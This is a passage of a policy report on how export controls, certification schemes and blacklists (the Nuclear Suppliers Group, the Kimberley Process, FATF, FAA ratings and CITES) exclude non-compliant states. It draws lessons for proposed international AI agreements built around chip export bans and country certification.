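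The strongest evidence in favour of exclusion concerns threats by a single powerful supplier. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, used a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions against proliferation, and case studies. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions had failed to stop weapons programmes already under way, but the threat of sanctions had deterred other states from starting them. Governments that depended heavily on the United States mostly did not seek nuclear weapons. Those that went ahead had little to lose, so the sanctions imposed on them usually failed. Counting only imposed sanctions would leave out most of this success, just as it would leave out Europe's threat over steel.

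Nicholas Miller of Brown University set out to explain why nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. From 1976, American policy made military and economic support conditional on giving up nuclear weapons. Writing the threat to withdraw support into law raised the chance that exclusion would follow detection, which is q in the earlier model.

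In the same years, though, more states also joined the NPT, and the NSG published its guidelines. States that depend on the United States also tend to have its military protection, so they have less need for a bomb of their own. Miller's comparison of more and less dependent states helps account for the changes over time, but it can't fully separate the effect of dependence from that of protection.

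South Korea and Taiwan gave up programmes they had already started. Washington linked South Korea's planned purchase of a French reprocessing plant to finance for an American power reactor and to the wider alliance, and Seoul cancelled the purchase in early 1976. South Korea stood to lose not only nuclear goods but also support against North Korea, an especially severe cross-countermeasure. A treaty body that could suspend only chip sales would have far less leverage.

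Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* examines Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and France in more depth. Pakistan's history shows how a supplier's other interests can weaken its threat to cut off aid. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, then resumed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan a valuable partner. It cut off aid again in 1990, by which time Pakistan could build a bomb.

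In an early case of withholding compute, the United States refused in the mid-1960s to license the export of powerful computers for the French weapons programme. France responded by launching a state plan to build up its own computer industry, and it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. The refusal may have caused some delay, but it also gave the French government a reason to reduce its dependence on American suppliers.

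### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor in the 1970s and took designs back to Pakistan. He later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. American and British intelligence helped expose the network in 2003, when authorities intercepted a shipment bound for Libya. Khan confessed publicly in February 2004.

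His network used gaps that licensing by NSG members could not easily close. The designs had already left Europe, and Pakistan was outside both the NPT and the NSG. Some of the parts came from a factory in Malaysia, which was also outside the NSG. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* criticises supply controls for overlooking how smugglers adapt, which leaves governments reacting to methods already in use. The suppliers' response fits this criticism. In 2004 they adopted a "catch-all" rule under which members can stop exports of unlisted goods that may be meant for a weapons programme. The Security Council also required every state to have export controls, including the many outside the NSG.

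The Khan network's customers had mixed results. Iran built a working enrichment plant, while Libya paid for a great deal of equipment but never got one, and gave up its programme in December 2003. Ellis (2001) had already concluded in *Beyond Nonproliferation* that traditional controls barely affect secondary suppliers such as North Korea, though they may slow a programme down or make it more expensive. The Khan case mostly supports this conclusion.

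Leakage might be easier to limit for chips at the manufacturing stage. Belfield (2024) proposes a similar regime for chips in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, and counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the NSG's dual-use goods, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

### The group in 2025 and 2026

The NSG had 48 member governments when it met in Cape Town in July 2025, its fiftieth year. The closing statement, *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, 2025), reaffirmed the guidelines and did not mention new members.

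India and Pakistan applied to join the NSG in 2016. NDTV reported that China and several other members opposed India's entry at that year's meeting in Seoul because India had not signed the NPT. China's chief arms control official, Wang Qun, said that applicants must be NPT parties and that China had not invented this requirement, according to ARY News' *China rejects bending rule for India to join nuclear club*. The NSG's own text is a little looser, listing membership of the NPT or an equivalent treaty among the factors that governments "should" consider. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani column in The News International, favours common criteria for all applicants over another exception for one country.

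Because the group admits members by consensus, the dispute has left India waiting. India's Department of Atomic Energy told parliament that the application was still under consideration and that India had no plan to sign the NPT in order to join (*India's Application for Membership to the NSG*, 2025). Slovakia restated its "constructive approach" to India's membership when Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited in 2026 (India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*).

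CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, lists strategic legitimacy and access to advanced technology among India's reasons for wanting to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The 2008 exemption already gives India access to most nuclear trade, so exclusion from the group no longer puts much pressure on it to accept the NPT. Membership would mainly give India a say over the group's guidelines and a veto over Pakistan's application.

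## How does the Kimberley Process shut non-members out of the diamond trade?

Unlike nuclear export controls, which restrict who may buy, the Kimberley Process mainly restricts who may sell rough (uncut) diamonds. Governments, diamond companies and campaign groups created it to stop rebels from using these diamonds to pay for wars, and its certification scheme began on 1 January 2003. Diamonds had helped finance the wars of the 1990s in Angola, Sierra Leone, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015).

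The UN Security Council had already banned rebel diamonds from Angola and Sierra Leone, but the stones still reached legal buyers because few people can tell where a diamond came from once it has left the country. The Kimberley Process reversed the burden of proof, so a parcel can't legally enter any participating country without the right government certificate. A state whose certificates the others don't accept therefore loses its legal market.

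### From the mine to the importer

Suppose a parcel of diamonds is mined in Sierra Leone and sold to a buyer in Antwerp. The scheme's rules, printed in full in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), recommend that the government license the miner and every dealer, and that dealers keep records of purchases and sales for five years. The exporter takes the stones to a government office, which issues a numbered, forgery-resistant certificate. The certificate states the weight, the value in dollars, the number of packets, the exporter, the importer and, if all the stones come from one country, the country of origin. The parcel travels in a sealed, tamper-resistant container.

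In Antwerp, officials check the seals and the certificate. They may open every container or select some according to risk. If everything is in order, they confirm the import within ten working days, and the importing authority tells the exporting authority what arrived. Otherwise they detain the parcel. Each government also publishes its imports and exports every quarter and its production every six months. Sierra Leone's recorded exports to Belgium should match Belgium's recorded imports from Sierra Leone, and Sierra Leone's total exports should be plausible given what its mines produce.

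The scheme is weakest between the mine and the export office. A certificate shows that a government vouched for a parcel, but not that a particular mine produced it. If a smuggler gets foreign stones into a dealer's stock before the export office seals the container, those stones leave with a genuine certificate. Merchants later sort and mix stones from several countries, and the certificate for a mixed parcel doesn't have to name those countries. The scheme no longer covers stones once they are cut and polished.

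### Non-binding rules, binding laws

The scheme's text says that participants "should" ensure that no rough diamonds come from or go to a non-participant. The scheme's report to the United Nations, sent with Rock's *Letter dated 24 November 2004 from the Permanent Representative of Canada* (2004), calls the scheme "a political, not a legal, agreement", so a government that ignored the rule would not break a treaty.

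Diamond traders are legally bound by the rule because the participants wrote it into their own laws. The EU regulation bans uncertified imports and applies directly in every member state. By late 2004, national authorities had seized dozens of shipments, and most of these cases had led to criminal charges. Nuclear suppliers likewise combine informal international rules with binding national licences. The diamond scheme's participants also obtained a WTO waiver to protect their trade ban from legal challenge.

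National laws refer to a list of participants, so governments can exclude a state by deleting its name. The Hong Kong government (2004) deleted the Republic of the Congo from its list eleven days after the scheme's chair announced the country's removal. The EU took about a month to put the Central African Republic's suspension into law, according to AWDC's *European Commission Regulation regarding CAR temporary suspension* (2013). Because the trade ban covers all non-participants, a violator faces it whether it is removed or leaves voluntarily.

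This ban is effective because nearly every producer joined. In 2003, 18 participants reported producing 147 million carats, worth almost $8.6 billion. Rock's report estimates that producers outside the scheme could mine at most 250,000 carats a year, less than 0.2 percent of the total. The scheme now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process Meeting in India to focus on sustainable natural diamond trade* (2026).

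### The states that lost their market

The founding text has no procedure for suspending or expelling participants. It provides for dialogue and review missions, which need the consent of the country under review. But it opens participation only to states "willing and able" to meet the requirements, and the participants have treated this as a condition for staying as well as joining.

| State | Left the legal trade | Reason | Returned |
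|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of the Congo | July 2004 | Exports far above what it could mine | November 2007 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Own export ban by 2004, UN ban from December 2005 | Rebels held the diamond areas | April 2014 |
| Venezuela | 2008, by its own choice | Failure to meet the scheme's requirements | 2016 |
| Central African Republic | May 2013 | A rebel coalition took power | Partly in 2016, fully in November 2024 |

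The Republic of the Congo (Congo-Brazzaville) joined the Kimberley Process in 2003 by passing suitable regulations. Global Witness' *Kimberley Process gets some teeth* (2004) points out that nobody had checked whether it enforced them. In May 2004, a review mission visited with the government's consent and found that the country's diamond exports were about 100 times its estimated production, according to IDEX Online (2004). Officials couldn't explain the difference. The excess diamonds were probably smuggled in from Angola and the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo.

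The chair removed the Republic of the Congo on 9 July. By October its government had agreed to meet a list of criteria for its return, but the participants did not readmit the country until 2007. Meanwhile, it could still trade with other non-participants. Lebanon had lost its place in April 2004 because it had not passed the necessary law, and Global Witness (2005) found that Lebanese customs data showed $156 million of rough diamonds imported from the Republic of the Congo. This trade was legal because neither country was a participant.

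Côte d'Ivoire's government had itself banned diamond exports, and its mines minister told the Kimberley Process chair in 2004 that he believed mining was continuing in rebel-held territory. The Security Council also required other countries to refuse the stones. It lifted that ban in 2014, after the civil war had ended and the government had introduced the scheme's controls.

Venezuela stopped trading voluntarily, so the participants did not have to decide whether to expel it. Five years later, in a communiqué, the Kimberley Process (2013) instructed its chair to state on the scheme's website that Venezuela could not trade in rough diamonds. To take part fully again, Venezuela had to host a review mission and show that it met the minimum requirements.

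### Eleven years of embargo in the Central African Republic

The Central African Republic is the best test of the scheme because its economy depended heavily on diamonds. It exported 371,000 carats in 2012, worth $62.1 million. That was about half of its exports and 20 percent of government revenue, according to Africa Confidential's *Diamonds fund rebels*. In March 2013 the Séléka, a coalition of rebel groups, overthrew the government. The participants suspended the country on 23 May through a written procedure. Nhlapo (2013), the chair, listed 19 supporters of the suspension, including Russia, the United States and the EU, and the trade magazine JCK reported that nobody objected.

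Mining continued after the suspension. The UN Panel of Experts (2014) found that buying houses in Bangui, the capital, still legally bought and stored diamonds from all areas, while smuggling grew and many dealers moved to Cameroon. Later that year, the UN Panel of Experts (2014) estimated that smugglers had taken 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, out of the country since the suspension. Belgian authorities seized 6,634 carats that had travelled through Kinshasa and Dubai to the Antwerp branch of a Central African trading company.

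The estimate covers well over a year, so smuggling seems to have replaced less than half of the lost legal exports. But the war had also disrupted mining, and the unsold stocks in Bangui account for some of the difference. Rebels were still among the main beneficiaries of the illicit trade, so the embargo took revenue from the state without cutting off the groups it was supposed to weaken.

In 2015 the participants tried to separate the two. The Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds* (2015) allowed exports from "compliant zones", districts under government control with no systematic rebel activity and free movement of people and goods. The Kimberley Process' *Operational Framework for Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds* required officials to photograph every stone and escort the parcels to the capital. Buying houses had to store stones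 from other areas separately and could not export them. A team of governments, industry and campaign groups had to approve each zone, and checked whether the size and quality of the stones matched their claimed origin.

Exports resumed in 2016 and eventually covered eight zones in the west, according to Financial Afrik's *Centrafrique reprise des exportations des diamants bruts* (2024). The legal trade barely recovered. LandLinks puts legal exports in 2018 at 11,526 carats, or 3 percent of the 2012 figure. It also cites a US Geological Survey estimate that the five zones then approved had produced 164,000 carats in 2017. If production was similar in 2018, about 7 percent of these zones' output was exported legally.

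Smuggling was probably the main reason, though some stones may have gone into storage. The embargo had given dealers three years to establish other routes, and legal exporters now faced far more paperwork. But *Illicit diamond flows CAR* (Verbruggen, 2022) cites estimates that smugglers were already taking 25 to 40 percent of the country's diamonds before 2013.

Further easing stalled after mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group arrived, according to IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*. The UN Panel of Experts (2023) found that armed groups still disturbed the areas proposed for readmission, though not systematically, and that government forces were restricting movement and extracting illegal payments. The participants lifted the rest of the embargo in November 2024 (Kimberley Process 2024). The United Arab Emirates, then chair, had pushed hard for this and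 had a commercial interest in it, because the Central African Republic's official diamond exports had gone to Dubai since 2016. But the campaign groups also supported the decision.

### Marange and the meaning of "conflict diamond"

Under the scheme's rules, a rough diamond is a conflict diamond only if rebels or their allies use it to pay for a war against a legitimate government, so the term doesn't cover diamonds linked to a government's own violence. This became a serious problem in Zimbabwe, where thousands of people had rushed to dig diamonds in the Marange fields after 2006. The army seized the fields in late 2008, and Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers killed more than 200 people.

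A review mission in 2009 found smuggling and military involvement in mining at Marange, and recommended suspending Zimbabwe. Kimberley Process participants instead agreed on a work plan and a monitor who had to approve exports from Marange, while Zimbabwe's other mines continued to trade. In November 2011 the participants allowed exports from named Marange mines. Global Witness, which had helped start the campaign against conflict diamonds, left the scheme a month later. IMPACT, another founding campaign group, formerly called Partnership Africa Canada, left in 2017.

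The narrow definition only partly explains why Zimbabwe kept its place. The Republic of the Congo lost its place in 2004 when the chair simply acted on the mission's findings that its controls had failed. No one had to show that its diamonds had paid for a war. Zimbabwe's controls had failed too, but the politics were different, because participants decide by consensus and Zimbabwe and its allies could each block a suspension.

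The consensus rule also makes the definition of conflict diamonds hard to change. In 2025 the diamond industry and African governments proposed widening it to cover violence by militias, mercenaries, private security companies and other non-state groups. The proposal failed at the annual meeting in Dubai that November because the EU, Canada, Britain, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine insisted on including violence by states, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025). Many African participants saw that as a threat to their sovereignty.

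Much of this dispute was implicitly about Russia, which mines about a third of the world's diamonds. In EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), the EU complained that participants couldn't even discuss how diamonds finance Russia's war in Ukraine. The EU had already banned Russian diamonds from January 2024 through its own sanctions. Members can evidently still exclude a state when the Kimberley Process won't, but their bans lack the near-universal coverage that makes a Kimberley Process ban effective.

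The chair blamed a "very small minority" for the failure and said that 30 countries had supported the new wording. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition disagreed, saying in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) that vetoes came from all sides. It also complained that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit. The meeting ended without a final communiqué or a chair for 2026, though India later took the position.

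The definition was back on the agenda when the 2026 plenary opened in New Delhi on 30 November. The president of the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, urged participants to settle it that week, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. The meeting was due to last five days, and participants do not appear to have announced an agreement on a new definition.

### Did the scheme reduce conflict?

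In a report issued by the United Nations (2013), the Kimberley Process participants attributed a "dramatic improvement" in the security of several diamond-producing countries largely to the scheme. But the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, before the scheme began. The participants' 2004 report was more careful and named the peace agreements alongside the scheme.

That report's figures for declared exports have the same problem. Sierra Leone's diamond exports rose from $10 million in 2000 to $76 million in 2003, but the country was at war in 2000, and peace alone would have brought many miners and dealers back under government control. Angola's exports rose from $644 million in 2002 to $814 million in 2003, also just after a war.

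The value of diamond exports from the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose 62.5 percent in 2003, from $395 million to $642 million, while their weight rose only about 17 percent, from 23 million to 27 million carats. Most of the increase in value came from a higher declared price, up from roughly $17 to $24 a carat. The authorities in Kinshasa gave more accurate valuation as one reason, along with strict adherence to the scheme. Better valuation can bring a government more tax, but it doesn't show that fewer stones were leaving illegally.

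Exports from the summer of 2004 are better evidence. As controls tightened in Central Africa and the Republic of the Congo lost its place in the Kimberley Process, exports from the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose by $20 million a month, reaching $81 million in July, as one would expect if smugglers could no longer sell their stones through Brazzaville. A few months of data can't rule out other causes, such as a change in prices, but the war's end in 2002 and 2003 doesn't explain a sudden jump a year later.

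Even this evidence concerns smuggling, not violence. To isolate the scheme's effect on conflict, researchers would need to compare areas where people can dig diamonds by hand with similar areas that have no such diamonds, before and after 2003. The scheme may well have made it harder for defeated rebels to finance a new war, but national export totals can't establish that.

### Diamonds compared with AI chips

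Diamonds are unusually hard to control because in several African countries anyone with a shovel and a sieve can dig them from a riverbed. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, come from a few factories, whose operators know exactly how many they have made.

Diamonds are also much easier to carry than AI processors. India imported about 106 million carats of rough diamonds for some $11 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). At 5,000 carats to the kilogram, that is about $520,000 a kilogram. An AI processor card that cost $30,000 and weighed 1.5 kilograms would be worth $20,000 a kilogram. The 140,000 carats that smugglers took out of the Central African Republic weighed 28 kilograms. Cards of the same value would weigh 1.2 tonnes, not counting the servers needed to run them.

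Chips would be easier to track than rough diamonds because a chip can carry a permanent identifier, while a rough stone has no serial number and changes shape and weight when cut. Chips from different suppliers also remain distinguishable when mixed, unlike rough diamonds in a mixed parcel. A buyer can still lie about who will use the chips, however. Training a model is the closest equivalent to polishing a diamond, because the finished model carries no reliable sign of which chips produced it.

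A diamond keeps its value for decades, so the dealers in Bangui could buy stones during the embargo and hold them for resale after it ended. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so hoarding them for resale is less attractive. But a state that wants to use the chips itself can still benefit from a stockpile.

The most important difference is that the diamond scheme mostly punishes a state by refusing to buy from it, whereas a chip embargo would refuse to sell to it. Diamond smugglers have to hide where a stone came from, so most of the fraud happens before the first certificate is issued. Chip smugglers would have to hide where a chip was going. Most of that fraud would happen after the first sale, so a certificate issued at the factory would do little to prevent it, and inspectors would have to find the chips again later in the buyer's data centre.

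Comparing statistics should also work well for an AI agreement. Officials caught the Republic of the Congo because it exported more diamonds than it could have produced, and members of an AI agreement could similarly compare factory shipments with the chips that data centres report. They could also copy the compliant zones by supplying inspected data centres in an otherwise excluded country. The Central African experience suggests doing this early, before buyers find other routes.

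Requiring consensus would probably do more harm in an AI agreement than it has in the diamond trade. Developers' methods change quickly, and a cap based on training runs might soon miss dangerous models built in other ways. If one member could veto any new definition, members might still be excluding states for breaking a rule that no longer covered the main risk.

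## What happens when countries rather than goods are certified?

A Kimberley certificate covers one parcel of diamonds. Some regimes instead rate a whole country by checking whether its laws and regulators meet an international standard. If they don't, others limit their dealings with people and companies there, including those that have done nothing wrong. Some proposals would certify countries' AI regulation in a similar way.

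The best-known example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It now also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons proliferation. Its standards are not legally binding and no treaty contains them. Most countries are not members but belong to regional bodies that apply the same standards. FATF can list a country that never joined it for failing to meet these standards, which makes the distinction between non-parties and violators less clear.

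### Getting on and off the lists

FATF relies on peer review. About five experts from other countries visit for roughly ten working days, after months of preparation. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), at least 27 more weeks pass before FATF's members discuss the experts' report at their plenary meeting. The country can dispute the findings, but the plenary decides the final wording.

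The plenary updates two lists each February, June and October. The grey list names countries with serious weaknesses whose governments have agreed to fix them by a deadline. For countries on the black list, FATF asks other states to require extra checks on transactions and, in the worst cases, to impose countermeasures. In October 2026 the black list contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF asked for countermeasures against only the first two, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

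Côte d'Ivoire went through the whole process in two years. FATF put it on the grey list on 25 October 2024, and the government agreed to a plan covering bank supervision, investigations and information sharing. In June 2026 FATF found the plan substantially complete and approved a visit to check that the reforms were working and would last. It removed the country from the list on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

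Countries leave FATF's increased-monitoring list fairly often. Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa left in October 2025 (Plenitude Consulting, *FATF Concludes Fourth Plenary Under Mexican Presidency*, 2025). FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026 (Business Standard, *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list*, 2026). In June it added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq and removed Algeria and Namibia (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2026), which left 22 jurisdictions on the list (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). The October plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, leaving 18.

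### Costs that no state ordered

FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country, but regulators may still encourage firms to consider the list when they assess the risk of a client or transaction. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) does so, while repeating that FATF asks for no extra checks.

Banks also have their own reasons to be cautious. A bank in a small country usually depends on a large foreign bank, its correspondent, to handle payments in dollars or euros. The large bank risks heavy fines if it passes on criminal money, and the small country's business may not be worth the cost of checking it. Lagarda and Verastegui add that many banks use automated compliance systems to rate countries by risk, and typically update the ratings only when FATF publishes its list. A new rating can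 trigger closer monitoring, lower limits or the suspension of a correspondent relationship. An honest exporter's payments may slow down even though no official has ordered it and nobody at the bank suspects the exporter.

Private enforcement doesn't depend on governments being willing to give up trade, because each bank cuts its exposure to protect itself. But nobody keeps the penalty proportional, and FATF can't order the banks to return after a country reforms.

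### How large is the penalty?

The highest estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), a paper written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017. Its main estimates cover 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. A country may be listed while it has other troubles, such as a fall in its credit rating, so Kida and Paetzold had to separate the effect of listing from the effects of those troubles. They used lasso, a machine-learning method, to select from 2,842 possible control variables those that best predicted capital inflows and those that best predicted listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with an ordinary regression that held both sets constant.

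Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an estimated 7.6 percent of GDP (95 percent confidence interval: about 4.6 to 10.5 percent). Both inflows and GDP are quarterly, so a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion would receive about $1.9 billion less per quarter around the time of listing. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans all fell.

The estimate rests on few cases, because only about 0.7 percent of observations involve grey-listing. It ranges from 4.8 to 8.2 percent, depending on how many quarters around the announcement count as part of the event. In a simpler analysis by Kida and Paetzold, inflows fell sharply and then recovered, so the estimate does not describe a permanent loss.

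Lagarda and Verastegui, working at the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect in data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same example. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the date of publication. Its suddenness makes slower-moving causes less likely, although an unrelated shock in the same quarter could still distort the result.

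When countries left the list, they recovered only 40 to 70 percent of what they had lost. Lagarda and Verastegui think this is probably because banks can end a correspondent relationship more easily than they can rebuild one. A government that expects only a partial recovery has less reason to finish its reforms.

Other studies found little or no effect. Kida and Paetzold summarise a study of 38 tax havens that found almost no systematic change in bank flows, and a study of 126 countries that found no consistent change in total foreign claims. Records from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions, show 7 to 10 percent fewer payments to countries after they were listed, but no consistent change in payments from them.

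The political scientist Julia Morse found that putting a country on the grey list reduced inflows through banks by about 15 percent, but missing data had left only ten listed countries in her sample. With 47 listed countries, the estimated reduction shrinks to about 2 percent and is no longer statistically significant. One possible reason is that banks consult many competing lists and buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, so they may learn little new from the grey list.

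The evaluations themselves also seem to have economic effects. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, used the timing of FATF evaluations to study stricter money-laundering rules. They found that trade between countries fell by 4 percent on average, but foreign direct investment rose by 8 percent. The added investment may therefore offset some of the standards' cost, at least for countries that avoid the list.

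The evidence supports a real penalty of uncertain size, probably well below 7.6 percent of GDP. But the threat works if governments believe that listing will hurt them, and finance ministers may expect more harm than the banks would cause.

### Better laws, same practice

Listing seems to change what governments put into law. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) concludes that listing significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. A parliament can pass such a law in weeks, and evaluators can easily confirm that it exists. Training investigators and winning convictions take much longer. The result can be paper compliance, in which a state adopts the required rules without enforcing them.

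FATF's president said in October 2026 that evaluators had rated 84 percent of the outcomes they assessed in the world's least developed countries as having low effectiveness (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). This suggests that many of these countries cannot yet do what the standards require. It doesn't show how much listing improved practice, since most of them may have started from a low level. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise warn that their results concern financial flows and don't show whether money laundering declined.

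Myanmar shows that a government can complete items on a list while its own forces profit from the conduct the list is supposed to stop. Fulcrum, a site on Southeast Asian affairs, describes the country's FATF evaluation as relatively strong on technical compliance but faults it for failing to note the military's role in illegal business. The military later seized power and continued with parts of the FATF action plan, setting up a working group and publishing an inspection manual. Myanmar has been on the black list since October 2022, and FATF will consider countermeasures if the country makes no further progress by February 2027.

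FATF has recently tried to measure results more directly. According to FATF (2026), its new round of evaluations puts more weight on results. Countries also get three years to complete the most important improvements (FATF 2025). The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that the October 2026 plenary also agreed to tailor assessments for countries with little administrative capacity.

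The second reform responds to the harm listing can do to poor states. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing economies. Haiti and Yemen, whose governments barely control parts of their territory, are on the same grey list as Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands. As Chayes and Chayes would predict, a penalty does little to improve compliance when a government is unable to comply. It may even make crime harder to detect if people start sending money through informal channels that banks don't monitor.

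A country's place on the lists is also an imperfect guide to its risk. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas notes that the entries for Haiti and Syria may be out of date because FATF postponed their progress reports. Politics may influence which countries are listed too. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, and Ukraine has pressed FATF to blacklist the country, but the February 2026 plenary again took no action, as Minfin's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026) reports. That outcome doesn't prove favouritism, but it would be easier to defend if Russia's financial controls had clearly passed the tests that other countries failed.

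### Ratings for aviation authorities

In civil aviation, the benefit that a country can lose comes from a treaty. The 1944 Chicago Convention requires states to recognise the certificates that other members issue to aircraft and crews, if the certificates meet minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the standards and audits whether governments can enforce them. Each state then decides whether to restrict airlines from countries that fall short. The European Union, for example, can ban every airline that a particular country's authority has licensed.

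The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments, which rate a country's aviation authority rather than its individual airlines (*International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*). Authorities that meet ICAO standards are in Category 1, and the rest are in Category 2. In 2000 the FAA merged its "conditional" and "unacceptable" ratings, so Category 2 now includes both authorities that narrowly miss the standards and those that fall far short.

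Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996 but lost that rating after an assessment in October 2018. Its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Costa Rica had regained Category 1 by April 2025, when the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) still listed Bangladesh and six Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

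This penalty is much narrower than the grey list's. It covers only flights to and from the United States and flights sold under an American airline's code, according to FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022). It does not affect the country's domestic flights or its routes to third countries. The freeze makes more sense as pressure on the government than as a safety measure, because passengers on the existing flights still rely on the authority that failed.

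Since 2022 the FAA has been able to freeze services at their current level as soon as it formally notifies a country of its concerns, before any downgrade, as Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* describes. This keeps airlines from expanding during a long review, but the country bears part of the penalty before the FAA has reached a conclusion.

### Wildlife suspensions that last for decades

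Customs officers enforce CITES, the endangered-species treaty, by checking permits, but its members can also act against a whole country. If a state neglects its duties and technical help doesn't work, members may recommend that everyone suspend trade with it in one or all of the species the treaty covers (CITES).

They use this power fairly often. At a meeting in early 2016, the treaty's Standing Committee acted against trade in grey parrots from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, chameleons from Benin, Cameroon and Ghana, and giant clams from the Solomon Islands, according to Save the Elephants' *CITES committee deploys trade bans, eyes September meet*. It also gave 14 states 60 days to send overdue annual reports or face sanctions. Members recommended suspending trade with three others that had failed to act on their plans against ivory trafficking, as tralac's *CITES meeting takes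 bold decisions in fight against illicit wildlife trafficking* reports.

In January 2018, trade suspensions under the treaty's review of heavily traded species covered 66 species-country combinations (CITES). For a 2025 meeting, CITES's *Review of Significant Trade in specimens of Appendix-II species* counted 91 combinations still under review, but these include cases where trade continues.

A state that faces suspension over a missing report can avoid it by sending the report. Resuming suspended trade in a species is harder, because the government may have to study the wild population, set an export quota it can defend or pass new laws. In 2016 the CITES Secretariat found 24 states with suspensions that had lasted more than two years, including some of over 10 years and a few of over 20. Many of these states wanted to resume trade but said they lacked the money or expertise. Only four of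 the 24 had laws that met the treaty's requirements.

A government that earns little from exporting chameleons has little reason to pay for a survey of them. But a suspension can protect the animals if it reduces demand, even when the government never reforms. The grey list, by contrast, achieves little unless the listed country improves its controls.

### Rating a country's AI oversight

An agreement on AI could copy the aviation freeze quite closely. While inspectors reviewed a country's AI regulator, the other members would stop delivering new chips to that country but leave its existing data centres running. This would prevent the country from stockpiling chips during the review and do less damage than a full embargo if the suspicion proved wrong.

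The members would not need to rate every country. In 2013 the FAA stopped rating countries whose airlines had not served the United States for four years and whose authorities had little contact with the agency. An AI agreement could skip countries without large data centres, which would spare many poor states an evaluation they have no capacity to pass. It would have to start rating a country once that country began building one.

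Over-compliance would be harder to prevent. Cloud companies that feared penalties might refuse all customers from a country with a poor rating, including its hospitals and universities. The members could reduce this risk by publishing a list of permitted services and protecting companies that provided them in good faith, but they couldn't force a company to keep customers it considered unprofitable.

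A good rating would also offer limited reassurance. Evaluators could test whether a regulator could detect an oversized training run by a private company. They would learn much less about a run by the country's own armed forces, which the regulator might have no authority to inspect.

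## Which AI agreements have been proposed with exclusion built in?

Researchers have drafted several AI agreements that rely on exclusion, though none is in force. The proposal closest to a country rating came from Robert Trager and colleagues in 2023. Their International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, modeled on the aviation, shipping and FATF regimes. Certified states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states inputs such as AI chips. A state might have to adopt both bans to earn its own certificate, in which case certified states would trade AI-made goods and AI inputs only with each other. An excluded state would regain access by earning a certificate.

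The import ban could hurt even a country that makes all its own chips, but it would face the same tracing problem as the Montreal Protocol's abandoned ban on goods made with CFCs. The other designs rely on a ban on chip exports, which is easier to apply.

### Certified states

Belfield proposes that an International AI Agency monitor companies and data centres directly, as the IAEA monitors nuclear facilities, though he thinks this differs from Trager's plan only in degree. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members could export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied with the agency's safeguards.

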